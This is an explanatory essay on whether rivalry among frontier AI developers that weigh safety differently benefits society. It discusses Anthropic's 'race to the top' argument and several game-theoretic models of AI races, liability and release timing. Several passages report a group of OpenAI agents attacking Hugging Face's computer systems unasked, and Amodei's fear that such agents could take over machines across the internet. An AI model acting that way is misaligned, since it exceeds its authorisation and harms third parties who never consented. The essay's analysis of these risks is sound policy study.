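# Does competition among AI developers that weigh safety differently make society better off?

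## The developers, the trade-off and the question

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The models learn from very large amounts of text and other data. By late 2026, the best find security holes in software and propose solutions to old problems in mathematics. Few companies can afford to train such models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME magazine, that the company's Claude 3 model had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and that he expected that year's frontier models to cost about $1 billion.

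Four American companies dominate the field. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* (2026) treated these four as the contenders. Microsoft also trains its own models, as do Chinese companies such as Alibaba, which makes Qwen. The leader is the developer with the most capable model at a given time, and every frontier developer behind it is a trailing developer. The gap between them can be very small. *AI #195* (November 2026), an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly review of AI news, put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one capability index and three points behind it on another.

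All of these companies profess concern for safety, and in the autumn of 2026 their leaders did so in similar terms. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match Amodei's offer to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article, collected more statements from the end of November. Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments and for a government power to block training or release. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Hassabis backed a global pact to keep humans in control, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, considered regulation necessary.

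These statements reveal little about how the companies differ, because a common rule (a limit or duty that binds every frontier developer at once) disadvantages a company much less than slowing down alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, 1,386 employees of frontier companies wrote that every company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself. Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept launching or announcing products in early October, according to International Business Times.

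The real difference between developers is their safety-capability balance, meaning how much capability, speed or revenue each gives up to lower the risk of harm. Outsiders can observe it only when a developer gives something up. In November, for example, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quoted Amodei as saying that this is a long time in a race where American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", and noted that OpenAI had also made delays recently.

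### The trade-off curve

Suppose two taxi firms serve the same town and each drives 500,000 trips a year. The slow firm takes 20 minutes to cross town and has one serious crash per 100,000 trips. The fast firm takes 15 minutes and has three per 100,000. With existing cars and brakes, neither firm can lower its crash rate without taking longer. The lowest possible crash rate at each journey time forms a trade-off curve, and each firm has picked a point on it. For AI, the trade-off curve is the best safety that developers can achieve at each level of capability with the methods they know.

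The town has 20 serious crashes a year, five from the slow firm and 15 from the fast one. Three different events could reduce that number.

| Event | Slow firm | Fast firm | Total crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| The fast firm slows to 20 minutes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| New brakes halve the crash rate at every speed | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Passengers move 100,000 trips to the slow firm | 6 | 12 | 18 |

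When the fast firm slows down, it moves along the curve, so its trips take longer and it loses fares. New brakes shift the curve for every firm that fits them. When passengers switch to the slow firm, neither firm drives differently, and the town is safer only because the slow firm carries more of the traffic.

The gains can also shrink or disappear. The fast firm might use its new brakes to drive faster, until it again has three crashes in 100,000 trips, and the town's total would then fall only to 17.5. The slow firm's reputation might attract 200,000 extra trips by people who would otherwise have walked, adding two crashes and cancelling the benefit of the passengers who switched. Similarly, an AI developer can use a better safety method to release a more powerful model rather than to reduce risk, and a trusted developer can enlarge the market as well as take a share of it.

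A developer that holds back a finished model moves along the curve. Anthropic did this in the summer of 2022, when it kept its first Claude model for internal testing. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic tried to move the curve itself by inventing Constitutional AI, a technique for training a model to judge its own behaviour against a written list of principles. A business that cancels ChatGPT and buys Claude only changes the market shares. People debating whether Anthropic "makes AI safer" often fail to distinguish these three effects, though evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

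The safety tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes from building a safe system instead of an otherwise equal unsafe one. The tax is not always positive. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models both better behaved and more commercially valuable. A developer has reason to adopt such a method even if it has no special concern for safety, so the dispute is about cases where the tax is positive.

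The town in the taxi example can count its crashes, but nobody knows the shape of the curve for future AI systems. *Core views* laid out three possibilities. In the optimistic case, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, so a developer could have both high capability and high safety. In the intermediate case, safety is attainable but takes a great deal of work. In the pessimistic case, no method can make a system safe once it is far more capable than people, and the only safe choice is not to build it. Two developers with the same concern for safety may therefore choose different points on the curve because they disagree about which case is true.

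### External harm and the social outcome

A passenger who picks the fast firm accepts some risk to save five minutes, but a pedestrian hit by its taxi never agreed to that risk. External harm is harm to people other than the developer and its customers, which the developer does not pay for. Amodei referred to this when he told Perrigo about "people outside the market transaction who didn't consent to that transaction", and he gave it as a reason for Anthropic's legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board may weigh a public mission against returns to investors.

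Competition for customers alone may leave some AI risks too high, because customers have little reason to pay for protection against losses that fall on strangers. A law firm that gets a false citation from a chatbot can complain or leave, but a model that helps someone build a biological weapon harms people who never bought anything. In a milder, real case in the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. The economic damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group that behaved as badly could take over enough machines across the internet to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

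To ask whether competition makes society better off, one needs a measure that includes the strangers. Here a social outcome means the benefits to users, minus the expected harm to everyone, plus how widely power is spread:

*W = B − H + λS*

*B* is what users gain. *H* is the harm from each possible event, multiplied by its probability and added up over both customers and outsiders. *S* is the spread of power, and λ is the weight a person gives it. People disagree about λ, and no experiment can settle the disagreement. *S* is still needed because a single very careful developer could score well on *B* and *H* while leaving a handful of people in control of an extremely powerful technology. Perrigo raised a version of this worry about Anthropic itself, writing that its structure still leaves power with a small and unaccountable group.

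For the worst harms, *H* depends on all the developers together. Suppose three developers have yearly chances of causing a disaster of 1%, 1% and 5%, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6.9%. If one of the careful developers removed its own risk entirely, or had never existed, the figure would be just under 6%. If it kept its 1% risk but led the riskiest developer to cut its chance to 2.5%, the figure would be 4.4%. A careful developer therefore adds a little risk by entering the race, and whether the world ends up safer depends mostly on how its presence affects the other developers' risks, which it could as easily raise as lower.

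### The founding of Anthropic and its argument

Anthropic is the main real example of a developer that set out to have such an effect. In 2020 Amodei was vice president for research at OpenAI, which had recently signed a $1 billion deal with Microsoft. He and six senior colleagues, including his sister Daniela, resigned late that year and founded Anthropic early in 2021. Seven more OpenAI employees soon followed. One person who spoke with Amodei at the time told Perrigo that Amodei distrusted Altman and Brockman, but Amodei said only that the founders trusted one another and shared a mission. According to Murgia's *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (2026), the group believed that AI needed a more responsible steward than OpenAI.

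Not all of Anthropic's founders thought the world needed another AI company. In *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation among them, one recalls that he was reluctant to leave because he did not know whether more AI laboratories would be good for the world, and that he argued for a long time for a nonprofit devoted to safety research. Several of the founders decided on a company because they needed capital. Anthropic had about 50 employees in 2022. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest such offering on record.

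Anthropic's published case for building frontier models was at first based on the needs of safety research. "We believe it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems", it wrote in *Core views*, and it gave several reasons. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how a method's behaviour changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone must produce convincing evidence of it, which also requires large models. Buying access to a rival's model would not be enough, since much of the work requires control over training. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, told Vox in 2023 that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by the lack of experiments on frontier models.

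*Core views* conceded that this created a "difficult trade-off". Research motivated by safety might speed up the release of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most careful researchers with systems far behind the frontier. The essay said much less about rivals. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a set of reading notes, objected that it discussed neither the incentives of the people involved nor whether other laboratories would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work. The objection is nearly right, but the essay does suggest in one sentence, without developing the idea, that profitable safety research might encourage other developers to invest in it.

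Amodei and his colleagues made the missing argument elsewhere, calling it a "race to the top". In the opposite, a race to the bottom, rivals each cut back on safety because the others might, and all end up less safe than they would choose together. In the founders' conversation, Amodei said that if a company can stay competitive and still act safely, "the gravitational pull you exert is so great" that others have an incentive to do the same. He said this pull comes from regulators, recruits and sometimes customers. Another founder compared it to building seat belts that every other carmaker can copy.

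*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest version. Amodei argues that other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, that good practices attract talented people and so lead competitors to match those practices, and that published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also denies that the phrase means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. This account is his own testimony, and as Anthropic's chief executive he has an obvious interest in it.

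The research argument depends on access to very capable models, which a developer could in principle keep to itself, but the argument about pull depends on visible commercial success, which brings its own pressures. In a February 2026 interview covered by Fortune (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Amodei spoke of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" on Anthropic.

### Three claims

Much of the disagreement about Anthropic, and about competition in AI generally, comes down to three claims that people often assert together.

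One is that society does better with several companies that weigh safety differently than with a single company. Anthropic's leaders must accept this, because Amodei wants AI companies to compete on safety, which requires at least two of them. Jack Clark, a co-founder who was then the company's policy chief, told Perrigo that he welcomed competition because he expected safer technology to make more money. David Sacks, co-chair of the American president's council on science and technology, defends variety for a different reason. He opposes Amodei's proposed legislation, arguing that giants could absorb its costs but the makers of small custom models could not. Murgia, on the other side, holds that the split between OpenAI and Anthropic produced a race towards ever more powerful models, in which each company believes it must press on because its rival is flawed.

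Amodei is also the chief advocate of the claim that a safety-focused competitor changes what others do. Few critics deny that it has some effect, but they dispute the direction. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards better safety practices, and that those practices remain badly inadequate. Over 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement criticising Anthropic's risk-taking just before its share offering. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised the statement. Others doubt that Anthropic's influence explains its rivals' behaviour. Rivals have since published policies like Anthropic's, but Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, points out that shared pressure from regulators could explain the resemblance.

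The claim that a trailing developer adds little has no equally prominent advocate, at least in that blunt form. It matters because a milder version supports Anthropic's decision to compete for the lead. *Core views* warned against leaving careful researchers far behind the frontier, and Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can pull others upward more strongly. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. In a footnote to the same passage, he grants that a company that is not in the lead can still exert this pull, though less strongly. Zvi uses that concession to argue that if a developer can exert the pull from second place, the case for accepting the drawbacks of being first is much weaker.

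## How the number of competitors changes speed and safety

Researchers can't run the AI industry once with two frontier developers and again with five to compare the results, so they use mathematical models of the race. The modeller specifies the players, their options and what each can gain or lose, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, as in a race to the bottom.

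In most of these models, a developer with one rival takes less care than a developer with none. Results differ on whether a third, fourth or fifth competitor reduces care further, largely because the models are built on different assumptions about what the winner gets, who suffers when a system fails and whether a developer can recover from a failure.

### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams never finish,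 so their safety levels do not directly affect the chance of disaster. When μ is high, teams differ widely in capability, so skipping precautions helps a team relatively little.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − *e* if another team's does, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A disaster gives every team 0, whoever caused it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, points out that this last assumption means a disaster affects all teams equally.

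Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, enmity is 0.5, and the most capable team leads the second by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team could win by choosing anything below 0.5. Its chance of success would then be almost 50%, and since success is worth 1, its payoff would be nearly 0.5. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so the second team would overtake. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team would have to go below 0.3 to win, for a payoff just under 0.3. Letting the leader win would be worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the second team would gain nothing by overtaking. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most 0.6 without being overtaken, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster.

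More generally, if the leader has safety *s* and a lead of Δ, overtaking pays the second team *s* − Δ and staying behind pays *s*(1 − *e*). Staying behind is at least as good as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses

*s = Δ / e*

or total safety if its lead is larger than *e*. A leader with half the lead can afford only half the safety.

The number of teams matters here because it affects the size of the lead. With *n* teams, the average gap between the best and the second best is μ/(*n* + 1). If μ is 1, the gap averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five. A larger field makes a close second more likely, although the teams in third and fourth place do not threaten the leader. A crowded field with one team far ahead would be safer than a close race between two. According to Amodei, the American frontier developers are in a close race.

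Armstrong and his co-authors also considered the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that trims its safety slightly becomes more likely to win. It also risks causing a disaster itself, but it takes on that extra risk only if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. As *n* grows, each team has less reason to be careful, and the equilibrium safety level, μ/(*en*), falls. The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when μ is 2 and enmity (*e*) is 1.

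| What teams know | 2 teams | 3 teams | 4 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 61% |

The danger increases with the number of teams in every row. It also increases with information in every column, which Armstrong and colleagues themselves called surprising. A leader that knows it has a close rival cuts its safety to stay in front, while a team that knows nothing has to choose for the average case. (When both μ and enmity are low, the order of the last two rows can reverse.)

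Adding teams makes disaster less likely in one situation, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Teams with low capability then take the risks, because they have no other way to win, but they are less likely to win in a larger field. With enmity at 0.5 and μ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, at 5, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3% for five. With μ at 1, the chance rises from 56% for two teams to 72% for five. Armstrong and his co-authors thought that dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and they recommended encouraging groups to merge and building trust to reduce enmity.

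These results depend on the assumptions that there is one race with one winner and that safety only puts a developer at a disadvantage. Under these assumptions, a developer cannot come second and still sell a good product, and it cannot improve its safety after seeing how an early release behaves.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first. Spending on safety makes the AGI less likely to cause an existential catastrophe, which they call "doom", but delays the AGI.

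They then held the industry's total resources constant and divided them among more firms. Each firm put a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety, so AGI arrived sooner and was more likely to be catastrophic. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes", Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches.

The assumption of a fixed pool of resources matters when applying this result to a real company. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, they divided a pool of talent, as in the change Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors studied. But Anthropic also raised many billions of dollars, some of which might never have gone into frontier AI otherwise. A new company can therefore both split the industry's resources and add to them, and adding resources has a different effect in the model.

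#### Racing for a prize of negative value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI as long as the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the risk is so high that the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway.

A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose a company would gain 10 from building AGI safely and lose 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Building AGI has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12, so a company without rivals would not build it. Now suppose five equal companies are racing, and one considers dropping out. If it leaves, it still faces a 20% chance of catastrophe from the others, an expected loss of 20. If it stays, it faces the same expected loss but also has a one in five chance of winning, which adds an expected gain of 0.2 × 0.8 × 10,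 or 1.6. It expects to lose 18.4 by staying and 20 by leaving, so it stays, even though all five would be better off if nobody raced.

In this example, AGI stops being worth building when the chance of catastrophe passes 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the chance is 5% with two companies and 20% with five, the critical number of companies is between two and five. The example assumes that the others would be just as dangerous if one company left. A company would have a stronger reason to leave if its departure made the others much more careful.

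*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by a different method, treating AGI as an investment that a firm can make now or later. It describes a "suicide region" where firms invest and deploy as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. A higher risk of catastrophe makes this region larger. The catastrophe would also hit any firm that held back, so fear of it gives a firm no reason to let a rival go first.

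The result also changes how to interpret AI companies' public statements. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that calls for industry-wide rules may not be purely public-spirited, because common limits relieve firms of the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. An executive who warns of catastrophe, asks for regulation and spends billions on the next model could be acting consistently. But an executive who exaggerates the danger could do the same, so this behaviour is not good evidence of sincerity.

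#### Extra resources, commitments and a cautious public project

In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms use some of them for safety. Above the critical number, extra resources make it more dangerous. This is probably because a firm that expects a valuable prize wants to protect it, whereas a firm racing for a prize of negative value mostly wants to avoid being beaten. A government that restricted every firm's computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry slower but less safe. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

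A single firm can improve the outcome if it credibly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly. According to UChicago Harris, its competitors should respond by slowing down as well, and every firm may end up better off. The firm must not be able to quietly drop the commitment, because rivals have no reason to slow down if they expect it to speed up again when it gets close to winning.

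A government could also enter the race with a project designed for safety rather than speed. In the model, the AGI is more likely to be safe if such a project builds it first, and the project's presence can also encourage private firms to be more cautious. This is an exception to the rule that more competitors mean more danger, and it depends on the newcomer's behavior. An ordinary new firm wants the prize as much as the others do and takes resources from the same pool. A public project can be instructed to put safety first and has no shareholders to satisfy, so its restraint may be more credible. A company such as Anthropic has both a public mission and investors, and the result for public entry doesn't guarantee that it would have the same effect. Even for a public project, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors claimed only that cautious entry improves welfare in some environments.

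#### A model in which two rivals are the worst number

Polborn, one of these co-authors, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors a year earlier, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and so more likely to win a contest among the players. But if even one player's restrictions are looser than a certain threshold, which nobody knows, a catastrophe strikes everyone.

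All players end up equally loose about safety. A player that is stricter than the loosest one lowers its chance of winning without lowering the risk, so it has reason to relax. The player that most wants to win sets the common level, and the more careful players' preferences don't affect it. This suggests that a careful company will not restrain the others merely by joining the race.

Adding players nevertheless makes the group less reckless. A small increase in strength has a good chance of changing who wins when there are two players but probably won't when there are ten, although the catastrophe would be just as bad. If winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, Polborn's formula implies that the pressure to loosen restrictions is about 10% lower with three players than with two, and about a third lower with five. A single developer would still be the safest, and two would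 be the most dangerous number. The most reckless outcome possible remains an equilibrium for any number of players, since nobody gains by being strict alone.

This reassuring result about larger numbers assumes that all companies face the same threshold. Ten companies are then no more likely to cause a catastrophe than two that are equally lax about safety. But if each company's system can fail in its own way, every additional company adds a chance of disaster, even if all of them become slightly more careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows that more companies make each one race harder if the industry's total hazard at a given research effort does not depend on their number. When each company brings its own hazard, each can slow down while the total risk still rises.

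### Two firms choosing when to release

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a firm's decision about when to release a system it has already built. The model has two periods, and each firm's system is either safe or unsafe. A safe system earns a profit in every period when it is on sale. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe in the period when the firm releases it, and the firm is legally liable for some of the harm. The firm can then withdraw the system and prevent any further damage. The firm and society therefore survive the catastrophe, unlike doom in the AGI race.

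A firm that does not release its system in the first period can use the time for beta testing, which means trying out the system before the public gets it. The test never flags a safe system as unsafe, but it detects an unsafe system only with some probability. Passing the test therefore makes it more likely that the system is safe but does not prove it.

#### How much of the harm a firm should pay for

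To see the effect of competition, first suppose there is only one firm. A safe system would earn it a profit of 40 and give its customers a surplus of 60, meaning value beyond what they pay. An unsafe system would do total harm of 100. Society could therefore gain 100 or lose 100, so in a single period releasing the system is worthwhile for society if the chance that it is unsafe is below 50%.

If the firm were liable for the full 100, it would weigh that loss against its own profit of 40. It would release the system only if the chance of the system being unsafe were below 40/140, or about 29%, so it would often hold back systems that would benefit society. If it were liable for only 10, it would accept a risk of up to 80%. If it were liable for 40, it would accept a risk of up to 50%, which is also society's limit.

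The firm should thus pay for the same fraction of the harm as it receives of the benefit:

*liability = total harm × profit / (profit + consumer surplus)*

With these numbers, the liability is 100 × 40/100, or 40. Choi and colleagues divide each amount by the firm's profit and write the condition as *L = D/(1 + C)*, where *L* is liability, *D* total harm and *C* consumer surplus. *C* is 60/40, or 1.5, and *D* is 100/40, or 2.5, so *L* is 1, meaning liability equals the firm's profit of 40. They show that the condition also holds when the firm can wait and test.

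A firm should pay less than the harm it does because it also collects less than the good it does. Full liability would make it pay for all the harm while it still collected only part of the benefit. If firms could charge customers for everything their systems were worth, consumer surplus would be 0 and full liability would be right. The condition is harder to apply to the worst harms. If total harm were 1,000 instead of 100, liability would have to be 400. A large enough catastrophe would require more than any company could pay, and the model doesn't account for bankruptcy.

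#### Releasing too early and waiting too long

Setting liability correctly does not remove the effects of competition. Choi and his co-authors compared two competing firms with two firms that coordinate their release dates to maximise joint profit. They found that competition can cause a race to the bottom, in which both firms release early although their joint profit would be higher if they waited. It can also cause what they call insufficient entry, in which too few firms release early because each would rather learn from the other's experience.

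The table shows a worked example of each, using the paper's formulas. In both, the whole market yields a profit of 40 in each period if the systems are safe, and total liability is 40 if they are not. The two systems are similar enough that either both are safe or both are unsafe. Firms that release at the same time share the market. In the middle column, the chance that the systems are unsafe is 55%, tests detect every unsafe system, and a firm that releases first later keeps 75% of the market. In the right-hand column, the chance is 60%, tests detect 80% of unsafe systems, and the firm that releases first keeps 60%.

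| What the firms do | Perfect tests, large first-mover advantage | Weaker tests, small first-mover advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait and test | 9 each | 3.7 each |
| Both release early | 7 each | 4 each |
| Only one releases early | 9.5 for it, 4.5 for the other | 1.6 for it, 6.4 for the other |

In the middle column, releasing early is a bad choice in itself, because the expected result in the first period is a loss of 4 (0.45 × 40 − 0.55 × 40) and testing would have revealed everything the firms needed to know. But if one firm waits, the other earns 9.5 by releasing early, compared with 9 by waiting. If one releases early, the other earns 7 by doing the same, compared with 4.5 by waiting. Both therefore release early and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 9 each if both had waited.

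In the right-hand column, both firms wait. A firm that releases early alone bears the whole risk and earns 1.6, less than the 3.7 it would get if both waited. Its rival can watch what happens, enter only if the systems prove safe, and earn 6.4. Each firm would like the other to go first, so neither does, and they get 3.7 each instead of the average of 4 they would get if one released early. Because tests are imperfect here, an early release would have produced information that the tests cannot supply.

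#### First-mover advantage, similar technology and testing

A larger first-mover advantage makes a race to the bottom more likely. Choi and his co-authors gave several reasons to expect such an advantage in AI. Early users supply data that improves the model, a firm can use its best model to help build the next one, and customers who have built their work around one assistant find it hard to switch. If the first mover in the middle column kept only 60% of the market, its head start would be worth 1.8 on average, less than even a shared first-period loss of 2 for each firm, so both would wait.

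Similar technology also makes a race more likely, because a head start over a rival is valuable only if the rival's system turns out to be safe too. An unsafe system leaves the market anyway. In the middle column, both systems are safe 45% of the time, which makes the head start worth 4.5. If the correlation between them were 0.5 instead of 1, both would be safe about 33% of the time and the head start would be worth about 3.3. A firm would not release early alone for that, since it would bear the full loss of 4. But if its rival releases early, they share the loss at 2 each, and joining in becomes worthwhile. There are then two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both release early because each fears missing out. Choi and his co-authors found that this fear greatly widens the range of conditions in which a race can occur.

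When tests are poor, similarity also makes one firm's release a better experiment for the other, which strengthens the temptation to wait. Better testing makes both coordinated and competing firms more willing to wait, and the two distortions mostly occur when tests are moderately accurate. In the version that weights the two periods equally and sets liability equal to profit, the outcome also depends on how likely systems are to be unsafe. At moderate risk there can be a race to the bottom, and at higher risk firms may wait too long. When the probability that a system is unsafe exceeds about 73%, the danger keeps both firms from releasing early whether or not they compete.

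Society can benefit when firms wait longer than would maximize their joint profit. In the right-hand example, where total harm is 100, early release by both firms would be slightly better for society as well as for the firms. But if total harm were 200 and liability remained 40, early release would leave society with an expected loss of 40, against a loss of about 3 if both waited. Choi and his co-authors proved that when harm is large enough, society does best if neither firm releases early, unless the second period counts for much more than the first. For catastrophic risks, the concern is therefore the race to the bottom, and a firm's wish to let its rival go first is useful. For a system whose failures would be moderate, such as an assistant that sometimes gives wrong answers, excessive waiting could leave society worse off.

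To address these causes, Choi and his co-authors suggested that governments could support openly available models to reduce first-mover advantages, and give academic researchers more access to computing power to make methods more varied. They thought that regulating risky releases directly might be justified, since governments may have little influence over either.

A firm benefits from what it learns through an early release only if it can withdraw the system after a failure and doing so stops the damage. The model therefore suits a faulty product better than an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Choi and his co-authors also acknowledged that the firms in their model are identical and cannot invest in making a system safer, whereas real companies differ in their approach to safety, and they named Anthropic as an example.

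### What the models leave out

The models measure the danger to everyone or the firms' payoffs, and Choi and his co-authors add the benefits to customers. None of the models includes how widely power is spread, so someone who cares a lot about that could accept everything in *Racing to the precipice* and still prefer several developers to one merged team.

They also treat the race as a single event, or as two periods at most, while real developers release new models several times a year and so can learn from small failures and respond to one another. In *To regulate or not* (2019), participants work through many rounds of development, and those who ignore safety move faster but bear the risk of disaster themselves. A participant that follows safety procedures half the time runs the risk half the time. Ignoring safety is less attractive in such a race than in one where a disaster harms everyone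 equally. How well this describes AI depends on how much of the harm falls on people other than the developer who caused it.

Information can also have a different effect when firms make repeated choices. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms earn income from their existing technology and put that income at risk by developing the technology further. Either can stop, keep its income and avoid adding to the danger. If each can see at once when the other stops, and each is confident that the other is rational, they have good reason to stop. If they are less confident, stopping immediately and racing to ruin are both equilibria. Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), adds a safety threshold that advances over time, and firms face danger only when they move ahead of it. Racing is the only equilibrium when disaster risk, the income at stake and the speed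 of safety progress are low. When they are high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which firms don't move ahead of the threshold. Pacing is harder to maintain when firms can't see each other's capabilities.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowing a rival's capability makes a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that it helps firms hold back. Both can be right. In a single race, the leader uses this knowledge to work out how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. When firms compete repeatedly, a firm can use it to check that a rival has slowed down, and can speed up again if the rival cheats. Frontier developers currently compete repeatedly, but they might behave as if in a single race if they believed the next model would decide the winner.

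Fudenberg and Koh's results also show why paying customers matter. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, the prize comes from reaching AGI first, so a trailing firm has little to lose by gambling. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already sell products, and a catastrophe would end that income, which gives them a reason for restraint that firms racing for a single prize lack. But the same income pays for more chips and researchers, so the pool of resources is not fixed as it is in the model. Choi and his co-authors include customers, but these customers do not compare the safety of two systems before buying, and firms that release at the same time split the market equally.

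Finally, these models leave out the possibility that safety helps a developer sell a system. In them, safety only lowers a team's score, uses up part of a firm's budget or delays a release. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the Armstrong model on the web forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that development teams would need to be safe in at least some respects for their AI to be effective in the real world. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, makes them both safer and more useful. Where the safety tax is negative in this way, a second or third competitor could increase safety, because a careless developer would lose sales. But customers can exert this pressure only over faults they notice and care about, such as an assistant that deletes their files, and hardly at all over the external harm that most of the race models describe.

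## How one more cautious competitor changes the others' choices

Most models of an AI race give every developer the same attitude to safety, so they can show how a third or fourth competitor affects the race, but not what changes if that competitor is more careful than the others. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) lets developers differ and examines which of them a government should help if it could make computing power cheaper for some than for others. Investors who put billions of dollars into Anthropic do something similar, so the model also bears on whether a careful company's growth makes the industry safer.

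### Two ways of adding up the risk

Each developer in this model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. If it puts *x* into performance and *y* into safety, it gets

*performance: p = B xᵝ*

*safety: s = A yᵅ / pᶿ*

*A* and *B* measure how productive the spending is, and α and β measure how fast the results grow as spending rises. Safety, *s*, is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so an *s* of 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance of no disaster.

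The exponent θ represents the safety tax. If α and β are both 0.5, quadrupling the computing power for safety doubles the odds of safety, and doing the same for performance doubles performance. With θ at 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety, so a developer that quadruples both is as safe as before. With θ at 2, its odds of safety would fall by half. A negative θ means that better systems are also safer. Jensen and colleagues thought this could happen where customers accept only safe products, as with self-driving cars.

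A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance:

*q = p / (sum of every developer's p)*

A developer with a performance of 3 against a single rival's 1 wins 75% of the time. The winner collects a prize if there is no disaster. If there is one, every developer loses something, whoever caused it.

Jensen and colleagues calculated the overall chance of a safe outcome in two ways. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is the average of the developers' individual chances of a safe outcome, weighted by their chances of winning. If any developer can cause a disaster, it is the product of their individual chances of a safe outcome. The winner-only assumption suits a race towards one dominant system, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The any-developer assumption suits systems that can do great harm without being the best in the world. For instance, OpenAI's agents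 could have attacked Hugging Face whether or not OpenAI was ahead of its rivals.

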